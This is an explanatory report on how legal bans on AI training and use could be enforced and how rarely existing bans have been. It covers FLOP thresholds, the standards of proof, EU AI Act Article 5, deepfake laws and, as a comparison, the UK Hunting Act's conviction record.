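# Enforcing legal bans on AI training and deployment

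## What has to happen before a ban leads to a conviction?

A legal ban on AI is a statute that forbids people to build certain AI systems, or to use AI in certain ways, and sets a penalty for violations. The bans now in force mostly concern uses. The European Union, for instance, forbids some kinds of social scoring by AI. Lawmakers have since proposed to forbid the building of some systems altogether. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. It would permanently forbid AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel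 introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, in the same month. It is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government will not back it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

If a legislature passed such a ban, many people outside the legislature would each have to do their part before anyone was fined or imprisoned. A case could fail because of any one of them.

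### Training runs, deployment and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and its behaviour depends on their values. A training run is the computation that sets those values. The computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired output, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats with the next batch. The largest runs take weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale of its time.

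Deployment is putting the trained system to use. A company can deploy a model externally, for example by selling access to the public, or internally, by having it write code or run experiments for its own staff. A ban on public release alone would leave a developer free to train a forbidden model and use it in-house. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the US bill covers deployment "either internally or externally".

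A law that treats large runs differently from small ones needs a measure of size, and the usual one is FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a run is the total of such operations from start to finish. (Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.)

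Engineers can estimate the total in two ways. One starts from the design of the model: as a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use on every token, and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

The other estimate starts from the hardware. If 25,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations per second, and the run gets 40% of that speed in practice, together they do 10^19 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The models and chips here are made up to give round numbers, but for a real run the two estimates should roughly agree, because they count the same work.

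A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or ban applies. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill of 2025, defines an advanced AI system as one whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill presumably includes integer operations because chips can do some of the arithmetic of AI on whole numbers, and a developer could otherwise avoid the limit by changing the number format. A threshold measures how much computation went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do, since better methods get more ability out of the same FLOP.

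### From conduct to sanction

If a company carries out a training run that the law forbids, the authorities first have to find out about it. Investigators then have to secure evidence in a form a court will accept. A prosecutor has to decide to bring a charge, a court has to convict, and officials have to carry out the sentence.

ControlAI's own draft of the UK bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers several of these steps. To help detect offences, it would require designated suppliers of computing capacity to keep a register of their customers, the amount supplied to each and, if known, the purpose. All suppliers, designated or not, would have to report suspected offences, and employees could report anonymously to the police or another law enforcement authority. To secure evidence, inspectors could enter business premises and test the systems they find there, and the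 Home Secretary could order a company not to delete specified data. Penalties for the main offences would range from fines to life imprisonment, and on conviction the court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model and related equipment.

The draft does much less to help with the middle steps, prosecution and trial, and perhaps no statute could do more. Prosecutors in England first ask whether the evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction, then whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and they can drop a strong case on the second ground. The draft sends its most serious offences to trial on indictment, which in England normally means a jury, and jurors may acquit.

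The losses along the way multiply. Here are some invented numbers. Of the banned runs that take place, the authorities detect half. They secure usable evidence in half of the cases they detect. Prosecutors bring charges in 40% of the cases with usable evidence, and courts convict in 60% of the cases that prosecutors bring:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06

Suppose that out of 100 banned runs, 50 come to light, 25 leave usable evidence, 10 lead to a charge and 6 to a conviction. If officials then carry out the sentence four times in five (a company may be insolvent, or have its money abroad), fewer than 5 of the 100 offences end in an actual sanction. These rates are invented, but none of them would look scandalous in an annual report. Perfect detection would only raise convictions from 6 to 12 if the other rates stayed the same. A system that succeeded nine times in ten at each of the four steps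 to conviction would still fail to convict in about a third of cases.

Each rate in the calculation applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying the rates does not assume that the steps are independent. In practice the steps affect one another, since prosecutors bring fewer charges when they expect to lose in court. If a minister pressed them to charge in 80% of cases instead of 40%, they would have to take on weaker cases, the conviction rate would probably drop below 60%, and the number of convictions would rise but not double.

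### What the prosecution has to prove

Charging and trial depend almost entirely on the elements of the offence, the separate facts that together make up the crime. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act that the prosecution must prove. In a ban with a compute threshold, it might be training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A legislature can instead define the forbidden system by its abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), for example, refers to systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The choice matters at trial because an expert can calculate a FLOP total from a company's records, if the records survive, while two honest experts may well disagree about whether a half-trained model could have matched people across a broad range of tasks. Such disagreement is often enough to defeat the prosecution's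 case.

For most serious crimes, the prosecution must also prove the defendant's state of mind (*mens rea*). The requirements range from the state of mind that is hardest to prove down to strict liability, where the prosecution doesn't have to prove one. The example in the table is an executive responsible for a training run that ends up exceeding a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP.

| Rung | What the prosecution must prove about the executive | AI example |
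|---|---|---|
| Intention | She aimed at the forbidden result | She orders a run above the limit because she wants a model of that size |
| Knowledge | She knew that it was happening, or was practically certain that it would | She would settle for a smaller model, but has read the schedule and knows that the run will pass the limit |
| Recklessness | She was aware of a serious risk and unreasonably took it | Her engineers warn her that the run may pass the limit, and she lets it continue without a check |
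| Negligence | She fell short of the care that a reasonable person in her place would have taken | She never asks for the running total, though any competent developer keeps one |
| Strict liability | Nothing | A faulty meter under-reports the total, nobody could have known, and she is guilty all the same |

The terms in a statute do not always match the usual levels of fault. ControlAI's draft has an offence of "reckless disregard", but it extends to a person who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have acted otherwise. Many lawyers would call that negligence. The US bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Reason points out.

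An exemption is a case that the statute excludes from the ban. If a ban exempts runs for medical research, for example, a developer on trial will say that the model was for drug discovery, and the main question for the court is then what the model was for. ControlAI attaches a similar but vaguer phrase, "without reasonable excuse", to the offence of failing to take prescribed precautions in training. A developer might rely on it if its data filter failed because of a supplier's fault.

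In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof on almost every point, which means it must prove the facts to the required standard. Sometimes the accused has a lighter "evidential burden". They need only point to enough evidence to raise an issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it. For example, the developer with the broken filter might produce the supplier's fault report, and the prosecution would then have to show that the fault was no excuse. If the accused bears a full burden, they lose the point when the court is left undecided. ControlAI's draft has a defence that requires an individual to "show" three things: that they had no intention to take part in an offence, had no reasonable way of knowing about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

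A presumption lets a court treat one fact as established once the prosecution has proved another, often until the accused disproves it. Under the same draft, if a developer's work has materially improved an AI system's ability to break into computer networks, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. The prosecution then doesn't have to prove that risk, which would probably have been the hardest part of its case.

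The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. A criminal court may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt; English judges tell jurors that they must be sure. Civil proceedings, which can end in a civil penalty but not a conviction, normally require only that the fact is more likely than not. If electricity records and a former employee's account make it about 70% likely that a run passed the limit, that is enough for a civil penalty but well short of what a conviction needs, although courts decline to put a percentage on reasonable doubt. Some of the powers in ControlAI's draft require even less evidence. Reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences would allow an inspection, and the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity on a reasonable belief that it was breaking the law and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence.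 Officials may therefore be able to halt a run long before they have enough evidence to punish anyone for it.

The prosecution has to prove each element of the offence to the criminal standard. If the offence requires knowledge and the prosecution can't prove what the executive knew, the court acquits her, even if there is no doubt that the training run took place.

### What a low count of prosecutions can mean

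If a ban produces no prosecutions in its first three years, its supporters will say it works and its critics will say it is ineffective, and either could be right. Developers may have obeyed it. Hardly anyone may have been able to break it, since few organisations can pay for a frontier training run. Offences may have gone unnoticed. Prosecutors may have had strong cases but not pursued them because they lacked money or technical staff, or because they did not want to take on a large employer. The offence may also be so badly drafted that no conduct quite fits it.

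For a ban on frontier runs, the number of convictions is especially uninformative because the numbers are so small. If five companies each carried out one banned run, and each case independently had the invented 6% chance of conviction used earlier, the chance of no convictions would be 0.94^5, or about 73%. If no company broke the law, that chance would be 100%, leaving wrongful convictions aside. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after three years without a conviction, raise the probability of obedience from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.73), or about 58%.

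Better evidence of compliance includes projects that companies cancelled or shrank just after the law took effect, and returns from computing suppliers that show no customer near the limit. ControlAI's draft would require designated suppliers to report their total capacity and the share that goes to each large customer. The number of possible offenders also matters, and it is roughly the number of organisations with enough chips. Three years without a prosecution means something different if only six companies could break the ban than if six million people could.

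Undetected offences are harder to measure. Random inspection is probably the best test, since it does not depend on tip-offs. If random visits turn up breaches that nobody had reported, detection is weak, and the rate of breaches among the visited sites gives an estimate of the rate elsewhere. A gap between the files that investigators hand over and the charges that follow would suggest a reluctance to prosecute, especially if prosecutors' recorded reasons for closing files concern cost or public interest rather than the evidence. If the statute is defective, judges would probably throw out charges on points of law, or prosecutors would use some other offence, such as fraud or a breach of export controls, to deal with the same conduct.

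Even complete court statistics omit what the authorities achieve without a trial. ControlAI proposes that ministers set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of being charged does not deter developers who took the prescribed precautions from reporting accidental breaches. If the scheme worked, the authorities would learn of more breaches but might well prosecute fewer of them, and the country would rank near the bottom in an international comparison of convictions.

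## How often have existing bans on AI uses been enforced?

The AI bans now in force have led to very few publicly known penalties, except in South Korea, where police catch hundreds of people a year for making or sharing sexual deepfakes. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording, usually made with AI.) Elsewhere the number of known penalties is close to zero, but for some of the laws that means little, because their enforcers have had the power to act for only a few months.

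### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and Article 5 contains its outright bans. The original list, as given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, has eight entries:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
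- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- sorting people into sensitive categories by their biometric data
- live biometric identification by police in public places

Most of these bans have exemptions. Article 5 also bans practices rather than technologies. For example, software that reads emotions from faces is unlawful in an office or a school, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose, but a shop may use it on customers if it follows the Act's other rules.

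The Act punishes a breach with an administrative fine, not a criminal penalty. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Evidence of enforcement would therefore be investigations, orders and fines rather than convictions.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement. Whether this reflects neglect depends on when the authorities received their powers, and the sources disagree about the date. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that European Commission guidelines from early 2025 gave the same date, but argues that the right date was probably a year later.

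The law firm's reading fits the text better. Article 113 sets starting dates chapter by chapter, with 2 August 2026 as the default. The chapter on penalties starts earlier, on 2 August 2025, but the chapter on market surveillance, which contains the power to investigate AI systems, has no date of its own and so starts on the default date. As Simmons & Simmons point out, the penalties chapter mainly tells member states to write rules on fines and does not give a regulator the power to open a case. The Commission has since accepted the later date. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a May 2026 review of the bans, states that the rules on enforcing them "will only apply as from 2 August 2026".

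For the first eighteen months that Article 5 applied, companies had to obey it, but regulators lacked the Act's powers to investigate them. A member state could perhaps have given its own regulator investigative powers earlier through national law. But in May 2026, nine months after the deadline for designating regulators, the Commission reported that member states were still doing so.

### Were there breaches to find?

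digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary on a Portuguese government portal, attributes the lack of experience with Article 5 to an "absence of reported breaches". The Commission did not write that. It wrote that there was a lack of practical experience, which is a different claim, and its own analysis turned up incidents that Article 5 seemed to cover.

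The Commission's staff reviewed 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database, dated January 2024 to May 2025, and selected around 30% for closer study. Roughly two thirds of those, or about 750 incidents, either fell within Article 5 or were close enough to it that the staff asked whether the ban should cover them. The staff did not report how many of these the existing bans covered, though they gave live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work as examples.

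The figure of 750 is a poor estimate of the number of breaches. The database collects mostly press reports from around the world, many of them too short to classify, and the bans applied during only the last four of the seventeen months. Even so, the figure makes it hard to believe that there was nothing to investigate.

At least one company seems to have reacted to the ban on emotion recognition at work without any case against it. MorphCast, which sells software that reads emotions from faces, moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area in response to the ban, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Supporters of the ban could count the departure of a European supplier as a success, but MorphCast still sells the product, and European employers who want to break the law can presumably still find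 a supplier.

### Who enforces Article 5, and the first case

Responsibility for enforcing the bans is spread over dozens of bodies. In France, the data protection authority (CNIL) handles five of them, including those on predictive policing and facial scraping, while the audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection directorate handle the bans on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. An Irish bill published in February 2026 would divide the work by sector, with the Central Bank taking financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission taking employment, and the media regulator and the data protection commission each taking "certain" other parts. Poland plans to create a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the bans, according to Gazeta Prawna's *AI Act wchodzi w etap kar. Tyle zapłacą firmy za złamanie przepisów*.

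Dividing the work this way has some merit, because a labour inspector knows workplaces better than a new AI agency would. But each body may see only a handful of AI cases and never build up the technical staff to handle them. If an Irish bank used emotion recognition on its call-centre workers, three of the four Irish bodies might have some claim to the case, and each might reasonably wait for another to act.

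The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has a narrower share of enforcement. It supervises providers of general-purpose models (such as those behind ChatGPT), AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Its powers over general-purpose models and prohibited practices took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. AP's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies as enforcement began.

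Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation by a company it supervises, but they must give their name and contact details. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can use a separate channel, where they can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. This second channel probably matters more for Article 5's bans, since outsiders rarely know how an employer's software uses camera footage.

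The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent legally binding requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Some concerned safety and security. Others, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The requests concerned the Act's duties for model providers, not Article 5.

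By early December 2026, no European authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5. The closest to a first Article 5 case is in Denmark, where the national digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first supervision of a prohibited AI practice. The checks covered the telemarketing industry, among others (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Supervision (*tilsyn*) can range from a questionnaire to an inspection, and completing it does not mean that the agency found a breach.

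Fines may be a poor measure of enforcement. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects orders to correct a system to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

### The two bans added in December 2026

Two more bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission's May review explains why the original bans did not cover "nudification" apps. The bans on manipulation require a system to manipulate a person into doing something, and these apps harm the person in the picture without manipulating them into anything.

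According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company that provides an AI system breaks the ban on "AI nudifiers" if the system is intended to make images that undress people. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The ability to produce the images does not by itself make a system unlawful. This test is easy to apply to an app advertised for undressing people, but the authorities will need technical experts to argue about a general image generator whose filter fails once in ten thousand attempts.

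On the day these bans took effect, the Commission sent requests for information about nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It sent them under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the new bans were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

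European regulators have often used older laws against conduct that involves AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened a Digital Services Act investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In August a data protection authority imposed a large fine on an online platform that had automatically deactivated people's accounts, after 171 of them complained. The fine was imposed under the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and the company can still appeal (The National Law Review, *Automated Decision-Making*). The case of Clearview AI, an American company, is an even closer match for Article 5 of the AI Act. Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million under the GDPR in 2022 for building a facial recognition database from images on the internet, years before Article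 5 applied to that practice.

A count of Article 5 cases therefore understates how much European regulators do about the conduct that Article 5 forbids. Regulators could perhaps also impose much of any Article 5 fine without the AI Act.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Texas law

The United States makes publishing some deepfakes a federal crime, though it has no federal list of forbidden AI practices. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it an offence to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child, with lower maximums for some threats to publish such images. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement the Federal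 Trade Commission enforces.

The first conviction under the Act came in April 2026, eleven months after the criminal offence took effect, when a man in Ohio pleaded guilty. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, so prosecutors would have had a serious case against him without the new law. Still, few other AI bans have led to a conviction within a year.

Texas bans a wider range of AI uses than Congress does. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), in force since 1 January 2026, bans social scoring by government bodies, AI systems built or deployed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, and several other uses. Many of the bans depend on the developer's intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and he can sue only if a company fails to fix the problem within 60 days of being notified. Penalties run up to $200,000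 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

The attorney general does not appear to have announced a lawsuit under the Act by December 2026. Court records don't show how many notices he has sent, if any, because a company that corrects its system within the 60 days leaves no court file. He can also use the state's ordinary consumer protection law. His office relied on it in 2024 to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company selling AI to hospitals, over claims about the accuracy of its product.

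### Election deepfakes

More than half of American states have passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Some forbid deceptive deepfakes shortly before a vote, and others require a label. An early law, passed in Texas in 2019, made it a crime to create a deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Reported prosecutions under any of these laws are very rare, although several election campaigns have taken place since.

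Part of the explanation is constitutional, since American courts strongly protect political speech, including satire and many false statements. California's governor signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes on 17 September 2024. A man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law on 2 October. In August 2025 the same judge struck it down for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that would have required large platforms to block such content, because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

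The best-known prosecution over an election deepfake used older offences. In January 2024, before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. State prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. He had argued in part that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. The Federal Communications Commission, which can impose fines without a jury trial, had already fined him $6 million over the calls.

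Prosecutors lost their case against Kramer even though they knew who had ordered the calls and had recordings, and even though he agreed with most of their account. This suggests that evidence may not be the main problem.

### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston, Portland and more than a dozen other places followed. These are among the world's oldest bans on a use of AI. They bind government bodies instead of companies, and they usually carry no criminal penalty. Enforcement depends on reports to the city council, internal discipline and, in some cities, lawsuits by residents.

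Police have found ways round bans on facial recognition. In 2024 Douglas MacMillan reported in The Washington Post that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces, which had no ban, to run searches for them. In Austin he counted at least 13 searches that produced results after the city restricted the technology in 2020. In San Francisco he found five requests, none of which led to a match. A large police force with its own system could run far more searches than this, so the bans probably reduced use a great deal. But the public learned of the searches only through a newspaper, and there is no widely reported case of an officer facing a serious penalty for one.

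A city council that bans its police from using an AI tool has to rely largely on the police to report violations. For example, an officer who asks a colleague in the next town to run a face search may leave only an email as evidence, and the suspect may never learn that the search was used in the case.

### Why South Korea makes so many arrests

Making or distributing sexual deepfakes has been a specific offence in South Korea since 2020. Police recorded 156 cases in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. They caught 682 suspects in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers.

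Much of the increase came before parliament toughened the law in the autumn of 2024. That summer, journalists exposed Telegram groups whose members traded fake sexual images of classmates, colleagues and relatives. Victims came forward, and police began a special crackdown. The autumn changes raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing the images from five to seven years and made it a crime to knowingly possess or watch them. Public attention and police time probably affected the number of arrests in 2024 more than the wording of the law did.

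Several things make this offence easier to enforce than most AI bans. The victim is a specific person, who often recognises her face and goes to the police. The image is evidence of the crime, and officers do not need to understand the model that made it. The ordinary police handle the case, and they already have stations, detectives and search powers across the country, so no ministry has to designate a new authority first. Many suspects are people the victim knows, which narrows the search.

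The arrests are an imperfect measure of success. Children under 14 are below the age of criminal responsibility in South Korea, so some of the suspects cannot be convicted. Telegram long ignored requests for user data, and police have found it easier to identify teenagers who share images with schoolmates than the people who run the large channels. Even so, the hundreds of suspects in one year contrast with the near absence of enforcement under Article 5.

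The TAKE IT DOWN Act shares most of the Korean law's advantages, which probably explains why it led to a conviction fairly quickly. A ban on frontier training would have none of them. No individual victim would recognise a training run and call the police, the evidence would be on the developer's own computers, and an ordinary detective would not know what to look for.

### Which laws have had enough time?

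| Law | Enforceable since | Main enforcers | Known results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 5, original bans | August 2026 | National authorities, EU AI Office | Supervision completed in Denmark; no known fine |
| EU Article 5, sexual images | December 2026 | National authorities, EU AI Office | None yet |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | May 2025 | Federal prosecutors | First conviction in April 2026 |
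| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | State attorney general | No known lawsuit |
| State laws on election deepfakes | 2019 onwards | Mostly state prosecutors and courts | Very few cases; two Californian laws struck down |
| City bans on police facial recognition | 2019 onwards | City oversight, some private lawsuits | Known evasions, no widely reported serious penalty |
| South Korean sexual deepfake offence | 2020 | Police and prosecutors | 682 suspects in 2024 |

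Article 5 and the Texas law are too new to judge, but the GDPR offers a rough benchmark for Article 5. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, activists filed complaints against Google within days, and the French authority fined the company €50 million eight months later, in January 2019. A regulator that moved equally fast on Article 5 would announce its first large fine around April 2027. That is optimistic, because the French authority had been enforcing data protection law for forty years and many of the new AI authorities are still hiring. If there is still no fine or public order by the end of 2028, it will be fair to say that something is wrong.

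The election deepfake laws and the city bans have existed for years, and more time will probably not lead to much more enforcement. A court blocked California's law before prosecutors had any real chance to use it, and other states' laws are open to similar challenges. San Francisco's ban does not have this legal problem, but it relies mostly on violators to report themselves.

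## Why have older criminal bans produced few convictions?

Most bans on AI uses are too new for anyone to say how they will work out over decades, but some older criminal bans have a much longer record. The UK made female genital mutilation a specific crime in 1985, and England and Wales banned hunting with dogs in 2005. Both bans have led to fewer convictions than their supporters hoped for. China convicted a scientist over gene-edited babies in 2019, but under a law written for something else.

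### The hunting ban in England and Wales

The main offence in the UK Parliament's *Hunting Act 2004*, set out in one line in Section 1, is hunting wild mammals with dogs unless the hunting is exempt. The exemptions, in Schedule 1, run to nine paragraphs. They cover rats and rabbits, the rescue of injured animals, and hunting for "observation or study", among other things. A farmer may also use up to two dogs to drive a fox out of cover, but only to prevent serious damage (to lambs, for instance) or for a few other purposes. He must own the land or have permission to use it, and take reasonable steps to have the fox shot as soon as possible.

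Some exemptions are wider than they look. The falconry exemption sets no limit on the number of dogs, so a whole pack may flush a fox towards a bird of prey. The Fitzwilliam Hunt took a golden eagle out with its hounds. After the hounds killed a fox on New Year's Day 2016, magistrates rejected the falconry defence and convicted the huntsman, George Adams. His appeal to Cambridge Crown Court failed in 2019, but the prosecution had to prove its whole case again.

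Illegally hunting a fox in England carries a fine but no prison sentence. Parliament capped the fine at £5,000 until 2015 and has left it unlimited since. A court can also order offenders to forfeit dogs, vehicles and hunting equipment.

### What the High Court decided in 2009

The leading case on the Act concerns Anthony Wright, huntsman of the Exmoor Foxhounds. The League Against Cruel Sports, an animal welfare charity, prosecuted him privately over a hunt that took place ten weeks after the ban began. Magistrates fined him £500 after a four-day hearing, but the Crown Court cleared him on appeal after a five-day rehearing. Wright said he was protecting lambs and had brought a marksman to shoot the foxes. The first fox ran in almost the opposite direction from the marksman, but the court could not be sure that Wright had failed to take reasonable steps to have it shot.

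Prosecutors then asked the High Court to rule on what the Act meant. Both sides agreed that hunting is by definition intentional, so the prosecution must prove what the defendant intended. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Wright* (2009), the judges held that a person who is only searching for a fox does not yet "hunt" one, and remarked that there is no offence of going equipped for hunting. The offence is also too minor for English law to punish attempts at it. A huntsman who searches all day without finding a fox therefore commits no offence under section 1.

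The High Court also had to decide who must prove an exemption. In magistrates' courts, a defendant who relies on an exemption normally has to prove it, as a publican has to produce his licence. Prosecutors argued that the Act would be virtually unenforceable without this rule. The judges refused to apply it, because a court might then have to convict a man without being sure of his guilt. They gave defendants only an evidential burden. If Wright pointed to evidence that he was protecting lambs, the prosecution had to disprove at least one condition of the exemption, for example by showing that he used a third dog or had nobody there to shoot the fox. The court thought this workable and attributed the remaining difficulties to the Act itself, since Parliament had chosen not to ban all hunting.

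*Flushing out prosecutions* (Allsop, 2009) reported that both hunt supporters and animal welfare groups called the ruling a victory. The ruling may have had little effect on cases already in the courts. According to *High Court judgment on the definition of hunting*, a commentary on a website about the Act, nobody had ever asked the police to pursue a case based on searching alone.

### Trail hunting

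After the fox hunting ban, many hunts took up trail hunting, in which someone drags a cloth soaked in fox urine or another animal scent across the countryside and the hounds follow the smell. To an onlooker, it looks much like the old sport. If the hounds find and kill a live fox, the huntsman can say it was an accident, and hunting is an offence only if it is intentional.

This is a common defence, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track with plans to ban trail hunting?* (2026), and prosecutors can defeat it by proving that nobody tried to stop the hounds. They usually need film of the relevant few minutes to prove this. Protect the Wild's *The Hunting Act 2004*, a campaign group's summary of the official guidance to prosecutors, adds that the defence fails only if the huntsman had an opportunity to stop the hounds.

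The environment department (Defra) gives reasons to expect such accidents in its *Consultation on Proposals to Prohibit Trail Hunting in England and Wales* (2026). The person laying the trail often lifts the scented cloth and drops it again further on to make the hounds search, and huntsmen often do not know where the trail runs. A huntsman who does not know the route can honestly say that he thought the hounds were following it.

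Hunting organisations deny that the trails are a pretence. The head of the British Hound Sports Association called trail hunting "lawful, legitimate and well regulated" in Horse & Hound's *Time to stand up and be counted*. But Matt Longman, the senior police officer responsible for hunting, believes trail hunting provides a smokescreen, according to Defra's *Trail hunting set to be banned*. The League's monitors recorded someone laying a trail at only 4% of the meets they attended in the season that ended in March 2026 (Shipton, 2026, *Consultation opens on tightening of fox hunting ban*). The League campaigns against hunting, and its monitors could easily miss a trail laid before they arrived, but they would have to miss a great many to explain a figure that low.

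### Landowners and organisers

A hunt needs land, so landowners are an obvious target for the law. Section 3 makes it an offence to "knowingly" permit the use of one's land for illegal hunting. A landowner who gives permission for trail hunting can say he knew of no other hunting, and the prosecution cannot prove the offence without evidence of what he knew. The rules on hare coursing, a competition in which dogs chase live hares, are stricter. A landowner commits an offence if he "permits" a coursing event, without the word "knowingly", and spectators commit one by attending.

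The best-known case against an organiser is that of Mark Hankinson, a director of the Masters of Foxhounds Association. In August 2020 he gave online training to hunts, including one session for 103 hunt masters, according to ITV News' *Mark Hankinson* (2021). He told them that it was easier "to create a smokescreen" with more than one person laying trails. Opponents of hunting obtained a leaked recording, and prosecutors used a general law of 2007 to charge him with intentionally encouraging or assisting others to commit an offence (League Against Cruel Sports' *Hankinson Trial Information*). A magistrates' court convicted him in October 2021 and ordered him to pay a £1,000 fine and £2,500 in costs.

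Hankinson appealed to Southwark Crown Court and won in July 2022. He said he had been talking about dummy trails to mislead saboteurs, who try to disrupt lawful hunts. The judge accepted that a listener "might well" have thought he was encouraging illegal hunting (BBC News' *Mark Hankinson*, 2022). But the court also accepted that his job was to see that hunts obeyed the law, and thought it would be odd for his organisation to teach them how to get round it. His words could be read in more than one way, and the court could not be sure that he had intended to encourage a crime (ITV News' *Huntsman Mark Hankinson has conviction for encouraging illegal hunting overturned on appeal*, 2022).

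The prosecution lost despite having a recording of the organiser's own words. An executive who tells engineers to describe a large training run in a certain way "for the regulator" would probably have a similar defence.

The recording had more effect outside the courts, where landowners could refuse permission to hunt without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt. The National Trust, one of the largest landowners in England, suspended trail hunting on its land when the recording became public and ended it permanently a year later. In *Hankinson successfully appeals conviction for encouraging illegal hunting*, the pro-hunting Countryside Alliance complained of a "knee jerk reaction" by landowners after the first conviction.

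### How many hunts have courts convicted?

English and Welsh courts convicted 329 people under the Hunting Act from 2010 to 2017, according to annual figures that Defra gave Parliament. The average was about 41 a year, with a range of 22 to 56. The total includes poachers and hare coursers as well as members of traditional hunts. The Ministry of Justice's *Hunting Act 2004* (2018) explains that the official data do not count fox hunting separately.

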